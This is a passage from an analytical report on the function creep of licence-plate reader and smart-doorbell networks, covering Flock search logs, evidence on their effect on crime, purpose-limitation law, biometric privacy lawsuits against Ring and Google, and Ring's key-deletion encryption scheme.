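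Some departments conceded that the wording was inappropriate but defended the searches. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said that their two dozen entries all belonged to one investigation of fraudulent contracting. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had more than 150 entries, also defended the wording, saying that its detectives were copying terms from other agencies' case files. If these accounts are accurate, there were far more searches than investigations. Officers search by plate or description, and what they type in the reason field doesn't affect the results. A slur there shows how officers thought about a suspect, not that the software was searching for an ethnic group. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, came closer to searching for a group. They entered the slur for six searches with Flock's Convoy function, which finds vehicles travelling together, so those searches also covered a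 suspect's companions.

### School places, job applicants and loud music

The searches that EFF published in May 2026 are so ordinary that they are better evidence of function creep than the searches related to protest and ethnicity, which attract the most attention. Buford City Schools in Georgia has about 6,000 students and its own police. Between January 2025 and March 2026, its officers ran more than 375 searches to check whether families lived in the district. The district defended the searches as a response to residency fraud, which it said was a continuing problem because its schools are in such demand.

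A residency check needs to establish where a car is parked overnight. Some of Buford's searches covered more than 5,800 camera systems nationwide, so they could also have shown where a family worshipped, saw a doctor or went on holiday. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches about students at five schools. They said these searches concerned forms they already suspected were false (filing one may be a felony), but didn't say how much evidence they required before searching.

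Five agencies logged searches that appeared to concern employment. Police in Little Elm, Texas, for example, ran ten searches across 6,306 camera systems with "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason. A sixth agency, in Davidson, North Carolina, logged "Employment Background", but its chief called that a poor choice of words. He said the officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order, which a background check had brought up. Another 26 agencies ran searches over noise, including house parties, loud exhausts and, in some entries, just "music".

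Police in Ridgeland, Mississippi, logged residency, job background and noise as reasons for searches. When the city installed its cameras, the police chief at the time told the press that the cameras helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence". This is a clear example of creep by Koops's test, because the later uses fell outside the purpose the department had given the public, and each was too small for anyone to announce.

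### Immigration searches

404 Media uncovered the immigration searches in the logs of one small city, Danville, Illinois. It found more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal agencies, as favours to them, or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock and got the results by asking local officers. The reasons logged for the searches included "immigration", "ICE" and "ICE WARRANT". ICE also investigates other matters, so some of the searches may not have been aimed at deportation.

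Every search that gave "immigration" as its reason dated from after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. National policy had changed, and the towns' existing cameras could serve the new policy without a council vote.

A second route is through automatic alerts, which don't require a search. Many agencies compare passing plates with hot lists from the FBI's national crime database, which are divided into topics such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. In June 2026, EFF reported that one topic, "Immigration Violator", contains only records entered by ICE, including plates linked to warrants that ICE agents issue without a judge. Once an administrator turns the topic on from a menu, the local agency gets an alert whenever a listed car passes and can choose whether to tell ICE.

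Of the first 13 agencies to answer EFF's records requests, some had the topic switched on and others had it off. Police in Sparks, Nevada, had it on while their public web page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. They may not have noticed the setting. The town in the earlier parking-fines example also changed its plate readers' purpose by adding rows to a list.

### The Texas abortion case

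In May 2025, a sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". According to EFF, which obtained the log, the first search covered 17,684 cameras and went back a week, and the second covered 83,345 and went back a month. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* first reported that these included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

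Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock said the deputies were looking for her as a missing person and that she was never under criminal investigation.

Court and police records contradict much of this. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described the case as a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman's partner reported the abortion more than two weeks after it happened, and deputies collected the photographs and packaging he had kept as evidence. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her, and learned that Texas law did not allow it. Both plate searches carried the death investigation's case number.

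The sergeant gave a different account in a report he wrote almost a month after the search, when the story was already in the news. He said officers at the house had told him of a large amount of blood, and that he was worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. The detective's affidavit does not mention blood. It does record that deputies at the house asked the partner why he had waited so long to report the abortion, so they knew it was not recent. But the sergeant was not there, and the partner later faced charges over an alleged assault on the woman.

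The records therefore disprove the claim that nobody investigated her, but they can't establish what the sergeant intended when he ran the search. Langley told Forbes that the case showed the system working as it should. If so, the system's purpose extends well beyond carjackings, since the same search would have found her whether the deputies meant to help or prosecute her.

### How common these searches are

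Set against all searches, most of these counts are tiny. The table compares them with the totals where a total is known.

| Stated reason | Searches found | Period | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Hundreds | December 2024 to October 2025 | Under 1 in 12,000, if "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 |
| Terms for Romani people | Hundreds | June 2024 to October 2025 | Total for this period not known |
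| Immigration or help to ICE | More than 4,000 | Danville's logs, up to 2025 | Total in those logs not known |
| School residency, Buford | More than 375 | January 2025 to March 2026 | More than half of that agency's searches |
| Vague, such as "investigation" | About 2.4 million | December 2024 to October 2025 | About 20% |

A police chief could fairly say that protest searches are a tiny share of all plate searches. San Jose's police and other Californian agencies searched that city's plate data 3,965,519 times in about a year, according to EFF, or more than 10,000 times a day. Judging the whole network by its worst searches would give a badly distorted picture of how officers use it on an ordinary day.

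Residency checks were a negligible share of searches nationally, but they were the main use of the network by Buford's school police, rising to three-quarters of their searches in early 2026. A councillor should therefore ask for a breakdown of the local agency's own searches before being reassured by the national figures.

The vague entries are a bigger problem for these counts, outnumbering the protest searches EFF could identify by at least 2,400 to one. An officer who writes "investigation" may be looking for a murderer or a former wife, and the entry would be the same. EFF's counts are therefore closer to a minimum for searches that officers connected with protests, but not for improper searches, because an alarming entry can have a reasonable explanation, as in Wichita and Davidson.

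The stated reason for a search shows only what an officer typed. A mention of a protest or an abortion is often enough to justify opening the case file, but the other facts have to come from that file. The stated reason also doesn't show how police used the result. The Reason Foundation describes a case in Brown County, Wisconsin, where deputies used Flock for an ordinary reason, to look for a man with an outstanding warrant. The search also showed his trips to Michigan, where cannabis is legal, and deputies cited those lawful trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, as grounds for searching his car.

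### Networks in private hands

Private groups were early users of plate readers alongside police. Homeowners' associations, the private bodies that manage many American housing developments, were among Flock's first customers and still made up more than 40% of its business after four years, according to Gioino. An association can put a reader at its gate without a council vote. The reader records every visitor, cleaner and delivery driver, but public-records law generally doesn't cover its logs.

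Stores have also joined these networks. 404 Media's *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras* describes records showing that the Johnson County sheriff's office, which ran the abortion search, could search plate readers at 173 Lowe's hardware stores around the United States. It could also access cameras and gunshot-detecting microphones at dozens of Home Depot stores in Texas. Flock said that private customers have more restrictive sharing options than public agencies.

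Home Depot says it uses plate readers to prevent theft and protect customers and staff, and that it gives federal law enforcement no access. Even if that is true, local police can pass what they find to federal agencies, as SlashGear's *Yes, Home Depot And Lowe's Have Flock Cameras In Their Parking Lots* points out.

The Digital Recognition Network (DRN) belongs to the car repossession industry. Hundreds of repossession agents drive around with cameras that upload every plate they pass. Vice looked up one car and found photographs of it outside the owner's house, elsewhere in the city and in another state where the driver had visited family, each with a time and coordinates. Private investigators and insurers can build such a history without a town's permission because the agents collect it from public roads.

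DRN now also sells its data to other industries for detecting fraud, investigating insurance claims and "right-party contact", debt collectors' term for reaching the person who owes the money. Verisk, an insurance-data firm, describes a claims investigator who suspected that a policyholder had given a false address. A search returned more than 20 sightings in 60 days at or near a different address. This resembles Buford's residency check, though it concerns an insurance premium rather than a school place. Such searches may well catch people who cheat, but the database also includes drivers who have not missed a car payment, applied for insurance or done anything else to put their plates there.

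People can also search DRN's images for yard signs. A picture taken to locate a car can therefore show distant strangers the opinions that a nearby household wanted to share with its neighbours.

### New functions on installed cameras

Users can widen a network's purpose by typing a new reason for a search, and new software can widen what they can search for. Police with Flock access can now describe a vehicle in ordinary words instead of entering a plate, and the description may include a bumper sticker. O'Brien (2025), in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, lists colour, side damage and bird droppings on a window among the details the cameras pick out. This helps when a witness remembers a dented grey car but not its plate, but it also lets police search for cars by their political stickers.

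Stanley (2025), in *Flock’s Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sets out several other additions that Flock had announced or begun to sell:

- Police would be able to request live video or 15-second clips from cameras that had supplied only still pictures.
- A link to commercial data brokers would let them "jump from LPR to person", LPR being another name for a plate reader.
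- Businesses could put vehicles on shared hot lists and receive an alert when one appeared.
- Software would scan the movements of all recorded vehicles for patterns it judged suspicious.

Pattern software reverses the usual order of an investigation by examining everybody's movements to find a suspect, whereas an officer who searches for a car already has some reason to be interested in it.

Stanley also assumed, without an example, that searches by description could extend to a car's occupants and to pedestrians. Langley denied this in December 2025, telling O'Brien that a search for people was "a technical impossibility" because the cameras focus on vehicles. But Langley was describing the product as it then stood, and it is easier to change what a search page accepts than to remove a camera. A town that wants the limit to last should put it in the contract.

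Flock's expansion into sound is further removed from plate reading. The company also sells microphones that detect gunshots, and in October 2025 it announced that they would detect "human distress", including screaming. After EFF drew attention to the plan, Flock removed the references to screaming from its marketing but kept the word "distress". EFF says that development continued. Detecting screams might bring help to someone under attack. But microphones that a city accepted for detecting gunfire would then be analysing human voices, and false alarms could send armed police to a noisy playground.

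Flock has a commercial reason to keep adding functions. It confirmed to Gioino that more than half of its new revenue comes from products other than plate readers. Many of its customers have already paid for the installation, as in Volokh's street-lamp example.

### Do plate readers solve crimes?

Supporters of wide use argue that more searching catches more criminals. For a long time researchers could say little about this, because the best experiments tested an older product, readers mounted on police cars. In two randomised trials more than a decade ago, police patrolled some areas with these readers. The readers had no detectable effect on car theft in one trial. In the other, in Arizona, they led to more arrests and more recovered cars but no fall in theft. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates the technology "Ineffective" based on such evidence.

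Those results may not carry over to fixed cameras, which watch a road all day. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) followed cases in Charlotte, North Carolina, which had installed nearly 100 fixed cameras. Police solved more car thefts and robberies afterwards, especially where the readers were concentrated, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after accounting for other differences between cases.

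Atlantic City, on a barrier island, put plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, compared crime trends before and after and found that shootings, vehicle theft and property crime fell, but violent crime overall did not. The Reason Foundation notes that the city began a separate crime-fighting programme in the same month, and the study had no comparison city to help separate the effects of the two.

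The best estimate so far comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, who summarised it in City Journal. They tracked crime at 216 agencies from the month each switched on its first fixed camera and compared it with crime at agencies that had none. They put the comparison group at 1,800 agencies, while the Reason Foundation puts it at 3,108. Vehicle theft fell by about 11% in the first year relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation.

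The results for solving crimes are weaker. The rate at which police cleared vehicle thefts by arrest rose by about 16%. From the 2023 national rate of 8.2%, that would be about 13 more solved cases per thousand thefts. The increase also began in the months before the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. That push could also account for some of the fall in theft, and comparing with towns that made no such push would not separate its effect from that of the cameras. The share of stolen cars recovered did not measurably change, but recovered cars typically came back about six hours sooner.

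Other evidence calls for caution about promising any particular town an 11% fall. In their review, *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025) conclude that results depend heavily on how a department uses its readers. *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026) found that police clearance rates did not rise as the network grew. That comparison mixes plate readers with ordinary cameras and cannot show what would have happened without them, but a large effect on solved crimes should have been visible.

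These evaluations mostly measure crime in the place that installed the cameras. They don't isolate the benefit of letting a department in Texas search cameras in Illinois, or of running searches about matters such as residency and noise. The strongest finding concerns car theft, which is close to the towns' original purpose in buying the readers, so it lends little support to the later uses.

Flock Safety makes much larger claims, saying that police solve 700,000 crimes a year using its products, or 10% of reported crime in the United States. 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reported that Johnny Nhan, one of two academics named on the study behind that claim, said he would have done things "much differently". He also found police records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. More recently, Flock told Axios that it had aided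 about a million investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people.

A case may count as "aided" because a detective looked up a plate, even if other evidence would have solved it anyway. In a Flock survey of nearly 700 agencies, more than 40% said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) presents this as consistent with a working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, for which the company supplied installation data but no funding. Mourtgos and Adams found no measurable rise in the share of cars recovered. Both findings can be right if the cameras often find cars that would have turned up anyway.

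### The Brown University investigation

Averages over hundreds of towns can miss a rare but important case. Providence police asked Ring owners for video after the shooting at Brown University on 13 December 2025, but the gunman evaded capture for days. He wore a mask, used a hard-to-trace phone and switched the plates on his rental cars. O'Brien reports that surveillance technology was of little use at first. The breakthrough came when a man who had noticed the suspect's odd behaviour posted on Reddit about a grey Nissan with Florida plates.

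Police could then search for the car, which Flock's cameras in Providence had recorded 14 times since the start of the month. Detectives used the plate to find the rental office, which had video of the customer and a rental agreement with his real name, according to CBS News' *Controversial technology helped investigators track gunman*. Investigators connected the car to the killing of a professor in Brookline, Massachusetts, which happened two days after the Brown shooting. They then connected it to a storage unit in New Hampshire, where they found the suspect dead.

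The tip came first, and detectives might eventually have traced the rental without plate readers. But the cameras helped them get from a vague description to a name within about a day, while the public still believed that a killer was at large. Even the ACLU of Massachusetts, which opposes many Flock contracts, accepts that plate readers can play "a valid and important role" in targeted investigations.

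The search also depended on features that worry the critics. Police started with a description rather than a known plate, and they needed reads of a car that nobody had reason to suspect when it drove past. A system that kept only hot-list hits would have had no earlier record of the Nissan.

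## Setting the purpose, the default and the consent rule

Providence police used Flock's software to trace a gunman, and school officers in Buford used it to check where pupils lived. The software allows both kinds of search, so someone has to write down which kinds are acceptable. This has to happen before the cameras go live, because a department can describe almost any reason for a search as public safety afterwards.

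### A purpose that a search can fail

"Safer neighbourhoods" is a poor statement of purpose because any search would fall within it. In a 2013 joint opinion on purpose limitation, Europe's data-protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of wording that is usually too vague. Either phrase could easily appear in a camera contract.

A testable purpose names the network's targets, its users and the uses it excludes. It also names the trigger, the event that has to happen before anyone may search. A town with plate readers could rewrite "safer neighbourhoods" like this:

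| Part | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Suspicious vehicles | A particular plate, or a vehicle that a witness or a recording has described |
| Users | Law enforcement | Trained officers of the town's own police |
| Trigger | A public safety need | A stolen car, a missing-person report or a violent felony, with its case number |
| Excluded uses | Misuse | School residency, job checks, noise, debts, attendance at protests, immigration enforcement, abortion |
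| Anything else | Not mentioned | Barred until the council approves it in a public vote |

Buford's residency checks would fail this test. The search for the grey Nissan would pass, because the police were investigating a shooting and a witness had described the car. Requiring only a case number is not enough, since that rule would have allowed the Texas abortion search, which had a genuine case number from a death investigation.

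Without the last row, officers may read a list of exclusions as permission for everything else. But the row also bars good uses that nobody foresaw, such as finding drivers on a road that is about to flood. An emergency clause could let the police chief approve an unlisted use for 48 hours and report it at the next council meeting.

Somebody also has to check the wording against the software's settings, which in Sparks, Nevada, contradicted the published ban on immigration enforcement.

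A camera company could write the same kind of statement. Ring, for example, could state that Search Party looks for a dog someone has reported missing, on nearby outdoor cameras, for a few hours, and never for a person. Under that wording, Ring could not add cats without announcing a change, and camera owners could object.

### Europe's compatibility test

The European ban on incompatible uses of personal data stands in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also requires organisations to collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". An organisation that wants to reuse data without consent, or a law that permits it, has to weigh five factors:

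- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the organisation's relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with extra care for sensitive kinds such as biometrics
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption

Suppose a car park photographs number plates to charge drivers for their stay, and its owner then wants to sell the records to debt collectors. Charging for parking has little to do with locating debtors. Drivers expected a parking bill at most, but after the sale a debt collector may be waiting at their car. Encryption would not help much, because the buyer needs readable plates. The sale would almost certainly fail the test. Counting cars to decide whether to build another floor would probably pass, since it has no consequences for any particular driver.

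Most cases are less clear, and the regulation doesn't say how to weigh the factors or what threshold they must meet. The organisation also makes the first assessment itself and has an interest in the outcome. A written assessment still has some value against function creep. Koops complained that people fail to recognise a change of purpose, and completing the assessment requires naming both the old purpose and the new one.

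A separate directive allows police forces in the EU to reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. Britain has loosened its own version of the general test. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes, including detecting crime, that automatically count as compatible.

### Changing the terms after collection

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. The closest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 the Commission's staff warned companies against loosening their data practices, such as by sharing data with third parties or training AI on it, and telling customers only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms. The warning is not binding, but the Commission took a similar position in 2004, when it settled with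 Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented those details to marketers.

In 2023 the Commission also accused Ring of using customers' videos to train algorithms without consent, among other failings, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

A company can obey this rule and still widen its network as far as it likes, because the rule targets concealment and data that customers have already handed over. Ring announced Search Party openly, and a company that gives clear notice can apply new terms to future recordings. The rule protects bystanders even less, because they never accepted any terms that the company could break.

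### What defaults do

Once a company has announced a new use, the default strongly affects how many owners take part. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports an experiment on people who had filled in an online health survey. When they had to tick a box to hear about further surveys, 48% agreed, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to opt out. A review by Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 tests and found that defaults have a considerable effect on average, though its size varied greatly between settings.

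No such figure is public for Search Party, but Ring has the number of owners who have turned it off, and a regulator could ask for it. In a letter to Siminoff, an Illinois congressman noted that the feature is on automatically for devices that save recordings to the cloud and that turning it off takes six steps in the app (Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi, 2026). He put the number of Americans with Ring video doorbells at about 10 million. If one in a hundred of them left the setting on without knowing about it, that would be about 100,000 people.

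The best argument for leaving it on is that a search for a lost dog needs a lot of cameras. Suppose the dog passes n cameras and a share p of their owners take part. If the owners choose independently and the software never misses a dog, the chance that at least one participating camera finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 48% of owners opt in, as in the surveys, the chance that at least one of five cameras takes part is 96%. If 96% of owners take part, it is practically certain, so on these numbers opting everyone in by default adds very little. But if only 10% opted in, the chance would drop to 41%, and many app features have opt-in rates no higher than 10%.

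A third option is to ask every owner during set-up and preselect neither answer. Johnson and Goldstein tested this approach in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) by asking people to imagine choosing whether to be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The choices were hypothetical, and more people may care about organ donation than about finding someone else's lost dog. But if Search Party is as popular as Ring believes, it should lose few cameras by asking openly, and the owners who took part would have agreed to it.

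A default can also change after people have bought the product. EFF asked Amazon to promise that Familiar Faces, which is now opt-in, would always be off by default. Ring (2025) answered only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces," which would be true under either default. An owner or regulator who relies on opt-in should therefore want it written into the statement of purpose, where any change would be visible.

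### Why the owner's consent does not cover bystanders

When a company asks for consent, it asks the camera's owner, not the people the camera records. In its answers to Senator Markey, Ring left consent and deletion to owners. When he asked how it tells people approaching a home that a camera may collect their biometric data, Ring described no notice of its own. It normally notifies the account holder if police obtain data through a legal demand, but it mentioned no notice to the people in the recording. *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025) concluded that Ring's protections apply only to device owners and that delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, face the greatest threat.

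How well the deletion of unnamed faces after 30 days protects drivers depends largely on when the 30 days begin. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), Ring's help page describes removal after 30 days without a recognition. If so, a one-time visitor's template would be deleted after 30 days, but a courier who comes every week would restart the period with each visit, and the camera could keep their template for as long as they work that route.

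EFF gives a much longer period, saying that Amazon may keep a person's biometric data for up to six months if no owner has saved that person. A regulator should ask exactly which event starts the retention period, and whether deletion removes the template as well as the picture.

Google also leaves consent to the owner, advising owners to check local privacy laws before saving face data and to get the person's permission first where the law requires it. On the same page, Google suggests "mail carrier" as a label for someone whose name the owner doesn't know. An owner could perhaps ask a regular mail carrier for permission, but the camera analyses the face before it offers the owner a choice about saving it.

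However considerate the owner is, the software must analyse every face to tell who has consented. A strict consent rule therefore comes close to a ban on face recognition at any door that strangers use.

When a doorbell announces "Emma", a caller the householder knows, it does roughly what a glance through the window would do, as supporters of the feature could point out. But that comparison doesn't justify storing templates of people the owner doesn't know, because a householder at the window forgets most passers-by and can't keep a searchable record of the rest.

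### When the owner answers to the law: Fairhurst v Woodard

British data-protection law can make the doorbell's owner responsible to bystanders. Like EU law, it exempts purely personal or household activity, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held in the Czech case *Ryneš* that the exemption does not apply to a home camera covering a public street.

*Fairhurst v Woodard*, decided at Oxford County Court in October 2021, applied similar reasoning to Ring equipment. Jon Woodard had installed a Ring doorbell and other cameras around his home, saying they were to protect his property from thieves. His neighbour Mary Fairhurst objected that they also recorded her. Judge Melissa Clarke accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim and that the doorbell could lawfully film passers-by. She ruled against Woodard over a camera trained on the driveway and over the sound recording, because the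 microphones picked up speech from much further away than the video coverage could justify. She reasoned that less surveillance would have prevented crime just as well. She also found that his conduct towards Fairhurst amounted to harassment.

The judgment held that the same aim justified one camera's pictures but not another's, and did not justify recording sound. A good purpose statement should tie each kind of recording to an aim in much the same way. An owner can apply the test at home by narrowing the camera's view and switching off audio.

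A county court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one did not concern face recognition. Ring brought Familiar Faces to Britain in April 2026. British law treats a face template used to identify someone as special category data, which generally means a private owner needs the person's explicit consent. Someone who uses Familiar Faces on a doorbell that covers the pavement may therefore need consent from every passer-by and have no practical way to get it.

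### Illinois and the places Ring avoids

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers face geometry, fingerprints and similar identifiers. According to *Wise v. Ring LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), the Act requires a private company to publish a policy on how long it keeps such data and when it destroys them. Before collecting any, the company must inform the person in writing and obtain a written release.

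People whose data a company takes unlawfully can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Even so, if doorbells scanned 100,000 Illinois residents without a release, damages at $1,000 each would total $100 million.

Ring and Google withhold face recognition in Illinois. Ring also excludes three other places "due to specific legislation." The camera maker Wyze blocks its version, Friendly Faces, in Illinois and limits its functions in ten other places.

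| Place | The rule | Who can enforce it | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and release before collection | The people scanned | Ring, Google and Wyze |
| Texas | Notice and consent before capture for a commercial purpose | The state attorney general | Ring; Wyze in part |
| Portland, Oregon | No face recognition by private bodies in places open to the public | People harmed by a violation | Ring; Wyze in part, across Oregon |
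| Quebec | Express consent, and advance notice of a biometric database to the regulator | Mainly the privacy regulator | Ring; Wyze in part |

A state's biometric law can evidently keep a company out even if it gives residents no right to sue. The Texas law gives them none, but the state's attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over face recognition, which is a good reason for caution. Portland's ordinance covers places such as shops and would not normally apply to a private porch, so Ring seems to have excluded the whole city to be safe.

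EFF infers from the exclusions that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny in Illinois and Texas. The companies may just as well have decided that even a case they expected to win was not worth the expense. Google describes its Illinois restriction as a precaution. Whatever the reason, the law has kept face templates out of doorbells in Illinois, which has more than 12 million people, and it protects bystanders whether or not they know about it.

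The risk of large, predictable damages seems to influence where Ring offers Familiar Faces more than the strictness of the consent rule does. Ring offers the feature in Britain, where consent law is at least as demanding on paper, but a claimant can't collect a fixed sum merely for having been scanned.

The Illinois law has drawbacks as a control. Families there can't use the feature even if all their visitors would agree. The protection also depends on where the camera is, so a Chicagoan loses it when visiting a friend in Indiana. And the act leaves out physical descriptions such as height and weight, so it might not cover a camera that recognised people only by build and clothing, the signals Google added in 2026 for when no face is visible.

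### Can a bystander sue?

American courts have disagreed over whether it matters that a passer-by, unlike a customer, has never dealt with the company. In *Wise*, an Illinois woman sued Ring on behalf of a proposed class of bystanders that excluded anyone who had bought a Ring camera. Ring argued that a template without a name, address or phone number attached did not identify anybody. It cited *Zellmer v. Facebook*, in which a California judge had rejected a similar claim because Facebook had no reasonable way to notify everyone who appeared in its users' photographs.

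The Seattle judge let the case against Ring continue in August 2022 because Wise had alleged that Ring was building a system to label visitors as safe or suspicious. If it was, Ring might well know who they were. The judge did not decide whether the allegation was true. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer* that the Illinois act can protect people who don't use the company's product, but only if the template is capable of identifying them. Zellmer lost on that point. A company would find it harder to argue that its templates can't identify people if the feature is designed to recognise returning faces.

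Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Class Action Over ‘Person Detection’ AI Cams Moves Ahead* (2024) reported that two DoorDash drivers and a UPS driver from Illinois had defeated the camera maker Arlo's attempt to have their claims dismissed. The judge, Edward Davila, now has the main case against Google.

### The 2026 lawsuits

The suits filed in 2026 test whether bystanders have any protection where no Illinois-style law exists. Charles Sigwalt, a Virginian, sued Amazon and Ring in Seattle on 1 June. His complaint, Hecht Partners' *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), alleges that Familiar Faces collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives. He proposes a class of everyone in the United States whose face data the feature has collected, and another for Virginia. The claims rest on general laws, including Virginia's consumer-protection and computer-crime statutes and the common-law wrong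 of intruding on someone's privacy. Sigwalt also argues that Ring's own exclusions show the company knows how to respect biometric law and chooses where to do so. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, has filed an amended complaint and says the case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com*.

Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. Their two main arguments are that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs can't use broad state laws to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorise (Kimery, September 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

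The second argument is serious, at least in Virginia. Only the attorney general can enforce the state's data-protection act, on which the original complaint partly relied, and the act's definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs and video. Legislators considered the subject and chose much weaker protections than Illinois did.

Any bystander would have difficulty answering the first argument, because Familiar Faces gives people at the door no notice. They can't know which doorbells scanned them, so Amazon can object that they haven't shown that any did. In *Wise*, the judge gave the plaintiff a chance to obtain evidence because some of what she needed "lies solely within Defendant's control." The court in the new case could do the same.

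Eight Virginians filed the first of three suits against Google over facial recognition in Nest cameras on 29 June, and Californians filed the others in July. According to SmarterArticles, the Virginians admit they can't tell with certainty which devices scanned them or when, and they blame Google's design for this. They have never bought a Nest camera or accepted Google's terms for one. Levine (2026) reports in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* that the third suit also accuses Google of scanning children without their parents' consent and of not disclosing how long it keeps unfamiliar faces.

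Judge Davila combined the three suits on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs' joint complaint was due on 19 October and Google's response on 1 December. As of early November, no court had certified a class against either company or found either liable. The plaintiffs want damages for past scans and an order restraining the practice. The order would do more to limit the networks, because it could make both companies treat the rest of the country as they already treat Illinois.

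## Choosing where recognition runs and who holds the keys

The lawsuits over doorbell face recognition may take years to settle what companies owe to bystanders. Encryption can limit a network without waiting for a court, because software can't look for a face or a dog in a video that it can't decrypt. How much it limits depends on who holds the keys and which machine does the recognising. Home cameras follow four main designs:

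- With company-readable cloud storage, the company encrypts recordings against outsiders but can open them itself. This has been Ring's default.
- Under TAKE, which is to replace that default, Ring holds a copy of each key for 24 hours and then deletes it.
- With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the owner ever hold the keys.
- With recognition at home, the camera or a hub in the house analyses the video. The recordings either stay there or go to the cloud already encrypted.

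### When the company can open everything

The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Ring covered events between 2017 and 2020. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*, one employee spent several months watching thousands of recordings from intimate parts of female customers' homes. Ring found out only because another employee noticed. Hundreds of contractors in Ukraine also had almost unrestricted access to customers' video. Ring had to pay refunds and delete the data and algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully.

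Ring's staff did all this with access the company had given them, so nobody had to break its encryption. The algorithm training was itself function creep, because customers stored video to see who had been at the door and Ring used it to build products. When a company can read its whole archive, only its own rules prevent the next such use.

In January 2026 someone abducted Nancy Guthrie from her home in Tucson, Arizona. Her Google Nest doorbell had no paid subscription and was disconnected during the abduction, but investigators still recovered footage from what they called "residual data located in backend systems." They released pictures of a masked, armed suspect at her door.

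Few people would object to that use, but the case shows that a company may hold video its customer cannot watch. When someone asked Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, whether the same could happen at Ring, he said the company deletes footage in "real time". The Mozilla Foundation points out that Ring's privacy policy allows deleted recordings to stay on its servers for up to 72 hours.

If a company destroys the only key it holds to a video, it can't read any copies, including ones it has lost track of.

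### How TAKE works

Ring's white paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (26 August 2026) describes a scheme built on Messaging Layer Security, an open standard for encrypted group chats. Each camera has its own group, made up of the camera, the owner's phones and other viewing devices, and a "cloud member" that represents Ring's services. All members can work out the same keys from the group's shared secrets.

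The camera uses one main key to compute a key for each day, then each hour, then each five minutes, which makes 288 five-minute keys a day. It encrypts every frame of video with the current five-minute key before sending the frame to Ring. Anyone who obtained one five-minute key could open only five minutes of one camera's video.

The cloud member can read video, but it can't admit new members or change the group's rules. Only the owner's apps can add or remove it, so if the white paper is accurate, Ring can't quietly readmit itself after an owner removes it.

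Ring keeps the cloud member's secrets in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a server that has no permanent storage and that staff can't log in to. The system that guards the stored secrets releases them only to an enclave that proves it is running the exact software Ring approved. This protects the keys from a dishonest engineer or an intruder with altered software. It offers less protection against a decision by Ring, because Ring chooses which software to approve.

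Recognition also runs outside the enclave. When a feature such as Smart Alerts needs to examine a clip, the enclave sends the five-minute key to the service that runs the feature, and that service decrypts the video. The service should keep the key only in working memory and overwrite it afterwards. Ring says it is exploring ways to run these services inside enclaves too.

Deletion relies on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form, suppose that the enclave holds a secret s₁, which yields the first key, and can compute later secrets from it with a one-way function f:

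s₂ = f(s₁), s₃ = f(s₂), and so on

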